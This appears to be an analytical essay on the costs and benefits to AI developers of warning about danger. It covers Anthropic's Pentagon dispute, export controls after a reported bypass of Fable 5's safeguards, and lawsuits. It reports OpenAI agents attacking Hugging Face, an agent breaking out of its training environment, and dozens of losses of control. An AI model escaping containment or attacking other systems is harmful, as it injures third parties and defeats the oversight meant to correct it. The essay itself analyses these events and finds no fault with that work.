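Ding cites the episode as evidence that developers respond to signs of a rival's progress, and it is good evidence of that. But it tests only part of the model, because nobody had warned of a danger that might have made OpenAI more cautious. OpenAI also gave a second reason for the effort, a sudden improvement in an AI model it had been training since 28 August, and it might soon have tried the same problems anyway. The rumour seems to have brought forward a demonstration of that existing model, but the episode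 doesn't show that OpenAI trained its next model any sooner.

In Ding's model, a developer that stays silent does not provoke its rival. But Alpöge and Buckmaster provoked OpenAI before they had announced anything. Quanta Magazine reports that after word of their progress reached OpenAI, the two felt forced to publish before they had finished a readable account, and Buckmaster described one of their papers as "AI slop". They released their results 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. News of Mythos had also leaked early. If leaks are common, silence protects a lead less than the model assumes, and developers have less competitive reason to withhold warnings.

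The two sides then argued about credit. Buckmaster said that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because Alpöge worked for OpenAI's biggest competitor, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Bubeck disputed this, and TNW reported both accounts. He said he had never tried to take away credit for the pair's own work, and that his remark was about who could write up OpenAI's proof. He also said he had wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model, but did not know how to handle giving an Anthropic employee access.

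Buckmaster said the pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, and that it had not accessed any specific user's data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Researchers who want to keep a discovery from a frontier developer therefore have a reason to be careful about using that developer's tools.

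## What Anthropic gained and lost by fighting the Pentagon

OpenAI had responded even faster in February 2026, when it announced a contract with the Pentagon hours after the US government banned Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. Because of the refusal, it lost federal work and risked much larger losses, but Claude also rose to the top of the American download charts. The suspicion that Anthropic picks fights for publicity is plausible only if the new users were worth more than the lost business and the company could have expected them.

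### The two refused uses

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed some uses that its ordinary terms forbade, such as offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to fire. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

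In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept those two. In December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, began exchanging emails and draft contract language. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from certain defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

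The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a government that fears sabotage by a supplier does not normally compel it to keep supplying. At the same meeting, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He was threatening Anthropic and had little reason to flatter it, so his praise is more credible than most of what the company's partners say at product launches.

Anthropic's case rested partly on Claude's limitations. Amodei told the Pentagon that the model was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI is powerful enough to allow kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, but he also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about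 AI readiness* (2026) reported that some experts were frustrated by years of AI marketing that had persuaded the government to use the technology for high-stakes tasks. The theory that developers advertise power by warning of danger does not fit this episode well, because Anthropic was telling an important customer that its product wasn't reliable enough for some uses.

### The ban and the two court rulings

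On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, the Pentagon had agreed with OpenAI on limits similar to the ones Anthropic wanted.

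Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and the designation under a defence procurement law | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
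| Emergency request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, though she confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, but Lin found no sign of that distrust before the disagreement became public.

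The majority in Washington accepted the argument about trust. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It concerned only the 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), so it did not restore the wider bans that Lin had rejected. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

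Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

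Customers cannot see everything a frontier developer has trained a model to do, and the two courts disagreed about the risk this creates. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that nobody had explained why those tests would miss a hidden bias. Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao were more willing to let the Pentagon decide how much risk to accept. By their reasoning, a developer that publicly puts its principles above a contract gives the customer grounds to suspect that it will build those principles into the product. Many consumers saw the same behaviour as a reason to download Claude.

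### How many users the dispute brought

On Saturday 28 February, the day after the ban, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in the US, Axios reported. It did less well on Google Play, where it ranked fifth the following Monday and ChatGPT ranked second, according to Fortune (2026). The analytics firm Sensor Tower found a spike in people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*. Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, said more than a million people were signing up for Claude every day. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* attributed this partly to the dispute and partly to the growing use of AI generally.

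However, Claude was already growing quickly. Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026) reported on 1 March that, according to Anthropic, daily sign-ups had tripled since November. A day later, Fortune reported that they had increased fourfold since the start of the year, and free active users by more than 60%. Both periods began at least eight weeks before the ban, so these figures don't measure its effect.

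Payment records are more informative because they are weekly. The research firm Indagari analysed card transactions by about 28 million US consumers and found that new paid subscriptions to Claude rose most steeply from late January through February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. Nearly all of that period came before the ban. Newspapers were already covering the negotiations, so the dispute may have contributed, but Anthropic had also launched new products and run a Super Bowl advertisement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* reported that record numbers of former users also returned in February.

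Before the dispute, users had also begun to stay longer. The share of Claude users who left within 30 days had fallen from 55% to 46%, according to the January edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of briefs from Apptopia, which tracks app use. Between June and December 2025, the time the heaviest tenth of users spent in the app rose from 39 minutes a day to 186. Apptopia credited new features, including better coding tools. The ban probably added a burst of sign-ups to growth that better products and advertising had started, but no published figure separates the two.

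### How long political customers stay

Research on food sales suggests that such bursts fade. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) used household purchase records to measure the food company Goya's sales before and after its chief executive praised Trump in July 2020. Opponents called for a boycott and supporters for a "buycott", in which people buy a product to reward its maker. Although the boycott calls were prominent on social media, Goya's sales rose by 22%. They rose by about 56% in heavily Republican counties, and the study found no strong boycott effect in heavily Democratic ones. The overall increase disappeared within three weeks.

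Claude's gains lasted longer. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cited Indagari data showing that the number of US consumers paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and mid-May, eleven weeks after the ban, and that growth continued after the March spike in sign-ups. One reason could be that a subscription renews until the customer cancels it, whereas somebody who buys beans to make a point has to decide again on the next shopping trip. People who try Claude for political reasons may also find that it suits their work. But Anthropic kept releasing better models during those weeks, and steady growth in the total could hide the fact that many people who joined in protest had left.

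Even at ordinary rates of departure, most people who joined in a burst of sign-ups would soon leave. If a million people joined and 46% of those remaining left every 30 days, about 157,000 would be left after 90 days. At the earlier rate of 55%, about 91,000 would be left, so the improvement in retention before the dispute would leave Anthropic with over 70% more of these users. These totals may be too low because the rate of departure usually falls as casual users drop out, although people who joined only to protest might leave sooner than average. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT still kept more of its new sign-ups than Claude did, though the gap was closing.

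Most of the newcomers do not seem to have given up ChatGPT. By June, Claude's daily app users in the US had increased twelvefold since the start of the year, according to Apptopia. The number of paying consumers less than doubled over roughly the same period, so most of the new daily app users were probably using the free version or were existing subscribers who had started using the phone app. The share of ChatGPT users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May. The share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose too, from its January level of 58.3%, whereas a boycott of ChatGPT would have lowered it.

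ChatGPT users who installed Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days than in the 30 days before, according to Apptopia. In every other pairing of chatbot apps it compared, users spent more time in the app they already had after installing another.

### What the executives said the company would lose

Federal agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's order. The General Services Administration removed it from USAi, a government AI service. Private companies hesitated too. Three Anthropic executives described the damage in sworn statements, according to The Standard's summary of a Reuters report.

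| Business affected | Executives' figure, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| All expected public-sector business | More than $500 million a year |
| Future sales lost when a partner replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
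| A contract that one customer paused | $15 million |
| A contract that a financial technology company cut from $10 million | $5 million |
| Anthropic's total revenue for 2026 | A reduction of "multiple billions" |

The second row includes much of the first, and both include business at risk as well as business already lost. More than 100 corporate customers had also contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them.

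The four commercial deals add up to about $300 million, and the rest of the "multiple billions" estimate is a prediction. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said he had adjusted the estimate for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. Hegseth had said that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. If large companies had obeyed, the loss could have been enormous, because many of them do some work for the Pentagon.

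Anthropic also had a legal reason to stress the harm. To get emergency relief from a court, a company has to show that it would otherwise suffer damage that a later victory could not repair, and Rao called the impact "almost impossible to reverse". Lying in a sworn statement is punishable, so the individual deals were probably real. The company-wide forecast is harder to rely on, since the executives could choose pessimistic assumptions without saying anything false. Lin treated the evidence about worried contractors as undisputed, but the appeals court refused emergency relief in April and described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

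Later revenue supports the appeals court's description more than Rao's. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the company's revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue in the next two quarters was $11.6 billion and $17 billion, bringing the nine-month total to about $33 billion. A loss of $3 billion would have been more than a fifth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February, but it is only 9% of its revenue for those nine months. The expected public-sector business of half a billion dollars a year is less than 1% of annualised third-quarter revenue.

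These figures do not prove that Rao exaggerated. He was predicting what would happen if the government's measures stayed in force, and Lin suspended those challenged in her court 17 days after Anthropic sued. Revenue might also have been higher without the dispute.

The announcement of Mythos on 7 April may also have limited the damage. Within weeks the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying the model, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin thought these events were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. They also suggest that a developer can defy the government with less harm to itself if it has a model the government badly wants.

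Anthropic still did not consider the matter closed in October, when it warned in its S-1 that the fight could lead customers to postpone purchases or demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### Whether Anthropic wanted the fight

In a Pentagon memorandum of 2 March, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations" and of becoming increasingly hostile in the press. Amodei had indeed published an essay in January that called for limits on AI in surveillance and weapons, discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February, and announced his refusal before the deadline. But Michael wrote the memorandum three days after the ban, to justify it, and Hegseth had also presented the Pentagon's side in public.

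The private record does not look like preparation for a public fight. The two restrictions were about two years old, and the Pentagon asked to change them. Lin described the correspondence as "staid and respectful". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms. If the Pentagon had accepted, Anthropic would have lost a contract and gained very little attention. Amodei also kept exchanging drafts with Michael until 4 March. By then Claude was already at the top of the charts, so a company that wanted only publicity would have had no further use for a deal.

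The refusal also looks like a poor bet for a company that cared only about money. Before costs, replacing $150 million a year of Pentagon business would take 625,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for Claude's standard plan for a full year. Replacing $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean, would take about 8.3 million. Estimates of Claude's total consumer users in early 2026, including those who paid nothing, ranged from 18 million to 30 million, according to PYMNTS. Nobody at Anthropic could reasonably have counted on a contract dispute to add that many subscribers. The company might have expected the courts to limit the damage, or hoped to impress recruits and business customers, so a commercial motive can't be ruled out. But acting on that motive would have required unusual confidence, because Hegseth had spelled out the threat two days before Amodei's statement.

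Anthropic's decision to publicise its refusal could have been partly strategic even if the refusal itself was sincere. Once Amodei had said that the company could not agree in good conscience, it would have lost much of its reputation with staff and customers by giving way. This kind of commitment, known as tying hands, can strengthen a negotiator's position by making a threat to walk away believable. The government appears to have seen the publicity as a bargaining tactic, since both Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin's ruling on why the government acted does not settle how far Anthropic welcomed the attention.

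### What OpenAI gained and lost by agreeing

OpenAI gained a contract with the Pentagon and avoided the treatment Anthropic received. If its limits were similar to Anthropic's, it gave up very little for this. Amodei did not believe they were, and in a message to his staff on 27 February, which The Information later published, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Others thought OpenAI opportunistic because Altman had supported Anthropic's position before signing.

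The backlash was loud. One Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, and some critics cited a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a political group that supports Trump. The effect on use was smaller and harder to attribute. ChatGPT's daily app users in the US fell by 12% in the first months of 2026, according to Apptopia, but Microsoft's Copilot app lost 60% of its users without a comparable dispute, and the market had shrunk for two months in a row. Worldwide, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May.

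ChatGPT's share of the global market fell to 46.4% by the end of May, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, so Claude was not the only rival taking share from ChatGPT. The same Sensor Tower data gave Claude 245 million monthly users, so far above the estimates from early in the year that the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

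In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions could discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. They were defending Anthropic's freedom to object, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought OpenAI was wrong to sign.

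## When claims of power invite government action and lawsuits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Claude models because of what the models could do, whoever used them. By November, plaintiffs were also quoting developers' warnings in court. Calling a product dangerous may therefore expose its developer to government restrictions and lawsuits, even if the claim also wins customers.

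### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

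CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

The Commerce Department often tells a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has regularly done so to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was new in two ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it treated letting somebody use the model over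 the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

A first round of talks ended without a settlement, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of "trusted partners", US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, but to very few people.

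On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government, according to a letter from Lutnick described by DW. Anthropic also said it was adding cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers could use Fable 5 for only about three of the first 22 days after its launch.

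### Why the government acted

The government apparently acted because somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that the method gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic, however, said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the method revealed a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other models on the market could find them without any bypass. The government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

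Later events give the security explanation some support. The government restored access first to organisations that defend critical systems, and the commitments it obtained were about security. On 26 June another developer announced that it was giving its new models to a small group of partners first at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the officials' only concern.

The order was, however, poorly suited to preventing hacking. It barred a British hospital from using Fable 5 but would have let an American criminal continue using it. This may reflect the law more than anyone's motives, because export controls apply only to foreign access. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department might have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government accepted broader safety regulation of AI.

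Others suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. The government did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said had the same ability. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), a phrase vague enough to cover almost any demand. The order's short duration doesn't settle whether the motive was political, because a government using it as leverage would also lift it once it had what it wanted.

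A third explanation, from the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, was that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. He wrote that when a company keeps likening its product to a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Anthropic had never gone quite that far, but in April it had said publicly that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Mayer Brown thought reports of the models' offensive capabilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing a military risk, and many of those reports came from Anthropic.

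Claims of power cannot be the whole explanation, because the government imposed no such order in April, when the claims were newest. It acted only after Anthropic had begun selling a related model to the public and someone had reported a flaw in its safeguards. But the earlier claims made the flaw look more serious. If a company says that a capability is too dangerous for the public and that only its safeguards make a release possible, any reported failure of those safeguards is alarming. If a developer had said less about its model, the government might have contacted it informally instead of issuing an order.

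Objecting was also politically difficult for Anthropic, because it had asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models and repeated in its statement that the government should have this power. It could complain only that officials had used such a power without a transparent process or technical evidence.

### What the shutdown cost and earned

Anthropic has not published its lost sales, but its revenue run-rate gives a sense of their size. In late May the run-rate was $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion over 18 days. Anthropic could have lost about $230 million for every tenth of that revenue that would have come from Fable 5. If those customers had used the same number of tokens on an Opus model at half the price, the loss would have been about $115 million.

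Nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue still exceeded its forecast to investors, though that forecast may have depended little on Fable 5 because the model was so new. Fable 5 began to return on the first day of the third quarter, so the order can't directly explain much of that quarter's slower growth. The order could have contributed only by causing customers to leave or become wary.

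Customers had some reason to be wary, because a company that had built its work around Fable 5 lost access within hours, for a reason that neither it nor Anthropic could control. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI. Such checks are expensive for a multinational company, and a rival's unrestricted model does not require them. Kahn thought the order might also make investors doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier, though investors still bought its shares in November.

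The order was also an unusual endorsement, because a government that restricts a model has no interest in promoting it, while partners who praise a model on launch day may be selling it themselves. US officials also had some knowledge of their own, because the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. But if the officials relied mainly on Anthropic's descriptions of what the model could do, they repeated the company's claim without confirming it.

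An endorsement is worth less when nobody can buy the product. After the Pentagon ban, people who admired Anthropic could download Claude the same evening, but in June anyone curious about Fable 5 had to use something else. Anthropic even named a substitute, saying that GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 had done in the report behind the order. The comparison covered only one narrow ability, but a company that expected to profit from looking uniquely dangerous would not have wanted to make it.

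### Plaintiffs who believe the warnings

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. They asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any model more capable than their best on that date, and from letting AI systems do AI research on their own.

The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consist largely of the defendants' own words. The plaintiffs quote Altman's remarks from 2015, Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

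Critics who regard the warnings as marketing assume that companies exaggerate, whereas the nonprofits take the warnings literally. A defendant could reply that its executives were only speculating, but it would be telling customers, staff and regulators that they should not have taken the warnings too seriously. Anthropic would find this especially hard to say about its S-1, a legal disclosure in which it warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. Anthropic filed that version on 10 November, and the nonprofits quoted it in court two days later.

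Winning the case will be much harder than collecting the quotations. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thought the plaintiffs had good evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for the freeze they want. He objected that they treat incomplete understanding of a system as a complete lack of control over it, although people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict perfectly. A belief that a technology might cause a disaster also doesn't establish that existing law lets a judge halt it.

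California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI four days later. His suit is narrower and concerns an attack that had already happened. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

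Bonta offers OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as evidence that the company understood the risk. He also argues that its public assurances about monitoring its models and testing them in secure conditions were misleading. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly.

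OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This reply may not help OpenAI much, because it suggests that the company could have foreseen the danger, unless the other developers identified the problem only after July.

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models.

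### How a warning helps to prove foreseeability

In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in 1947. A precaution is due if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

cost of precaution < probability × loss.

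Suppose better isolation for a test environment would cost $2 million, and an escape would cause $100 million of damage. If the developer could reasonably put the chance of an escape at 1%, the expected loss is $1 million, and it may do without the extra isolation. If it put the chance at 10% in its own published report, the expected loss is $10 million, and it will struggle to explain why it did not spend the $2 million. The warning makes it harder for the company to argue that it reasonably expected the danger to be small, even though the system is no more dangerous than before.

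The two November suits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Neither suit is an ordinary negligence claim, but Bonta's argument about foreseeability follows similar reasoning, and other plaintiffs are trying to apply negligence rules to AI directly, according to Explore New Jersey's *Former New Jersey Attorney General Matt Platkin Takes OpenAI to Court*.

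Specific warnings are much better evidence than sweeping ones that a developer should have foreseen a particular harm. Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably end the world does little to show that OpenAI should have expected its agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to classify a model as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks is stronger evidence. This may discourage developers from giving specific warnings, which is unfortunate for the public because specific warnings are also more useful to anyone who wants to take precautions.

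A warning can also protect a company, because a customer who has read about a risk and uses the product anyway can less easily complain that nobody told them. That defence is less useful against Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Saying nothing about risks can also expose a developer to lawsuits. In June Florida sued OpenAI and Altman for allegedly concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so a developer that stays silent about a known danger may avoid making public statements that could be used against it, but create more damaging evidence that it concealed what it knew. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing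 new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### Who pays for the claims

If governments and plaintiffs went mainly after the company that talks most about danger, Anthropic would be the main target. In 2026 OpenAI was.

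| Action | Target | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, June | Anthropic | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Florida's suit, June | OpenAI and Altman | Alleged harm to ChatGPT users |
| Demand for information from 15 states, August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
| Federal Trade Commission demands, October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents |
| Nonprofits' suit, November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | AI incidents and the companies' warnings |
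| California's suit, November | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents |

Most of these actions followed something a model had done. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced the states' August demand, which came within weeks of the attack. The company that most publicizes its models' power seems most exposed when officials can choose their target freely, as they could in June. Even then, some of the harm soon spread to another developer, which had to restrict its own launch two weeks later. Mayer Brown warned that the government's reasoning could extend to any company selling AI products through the cloud.

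Meta seldom warns of catastrophe, but the nonprofits sued it too, quoting a mild remark by Mark Zuckerberg about "safety concerns". If the nonprofits won, Meta would face the same freeze as Anthropic. Legal risk discourages a developer from issuing a warning less when every large developer shares the risk and the one that issues the warning gets most of the publicity. The freeze would also keep the defendants in roughly their current ranking, while Chinese developers, whom the nonprofits did not sue, could catch up.

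These costs do not make claims of power more credible. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of leading the government to suspend the model, and suspension would cost the owner of an excellent model 20 and the owner of a mediocre one 2. The expected costs are 4 and 0.4. If being believed is worth 3, only the developer with the mediocre model gains from making the claim. Lawsuits over incidents have a similar effect, because a weak model is less likely to break into another company's systems and give anyone a reason to sue.

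The lawsuits may do more to make warnings credible as evidence of caution. California's complaint is damaging mainly because it contrasts OpenAI's warnings with the way the company allegedly ran its tests. A public warning therefore puts some pressure on a developer to act on it, since a company that warned of the same danger and then isolated its models properly would have much less to fear from its own statements.

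The lawsuits have not silenced anyone so far. About two weeks after California sued, the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI published new essays calling for limits on AI.

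## What holding a model back costs and earns

OpenAI's essay claimed that caution had already cost the company. In September, after an AI agent broke out of its training environment, OpenAI halted training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Outsiders cannot measure that cost, but rough arithmetic suggests how large such costs can be and how much of them a company can recover.

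### What a delay costs

Take Anthropic at its late-May run-rate of $47 billion, and suppose that a new model would add 20% to its revenue. The extra sales would be worth $9.4 billion a year, so a 60-day delay would forgo

$9.4 billion × 60/365 ≈ $1.5 billion.

The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, because a company that sells less also spends less on running its models. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, estimated Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) at 44%. At that margin, the delay would cost about $680 million in gross profit.

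The same method gives a very rough figure for Mythos. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Anthropic's revenue run-rate was $30 billion in April. Over the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, an extra 20% in revenue would have come to about $1 billion. That is about ten times the $100 million in credits Anthropic offered its partners. But nobody knows how many customers would have paid the Preview's high price, so the true figure could be much lower.

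A delay costs more if it also holds up later models. Fable 5 was on sale for only twelve weeks before Anthropic upgraded it. If a company launches such a model 60 days late but releases its successor on time, it loses the sales from most of the first model's time as its newest product. If the successor is late too, the company loses similar sales again. Pausing training is therefore usually more expensive than postponing a launch by the same number of days.

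Some customers won't wait, and if those who left for good because of the delay provided 1% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose $470 million a year at current spending. It would lose about $1.1 billion in sales over two years if their spending would otherwise have grown by 40% a year, as PitchBook estimated for existing customers. That loss could be nearly as large as the cost of the delay itself.

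### The cost of refusing the wrong people

A developer can avoid a long delay by selling the model with safeguards that block dangerous requests, but the safeguards also block some legitimate ones. Suppose 200 of every million sessions are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the rest will stop 190 malicious sessions and interrupt about 40,000 legitimate ones. More than 99% of the interrupted sessions will be legitimate, and many will belong to paying customers.

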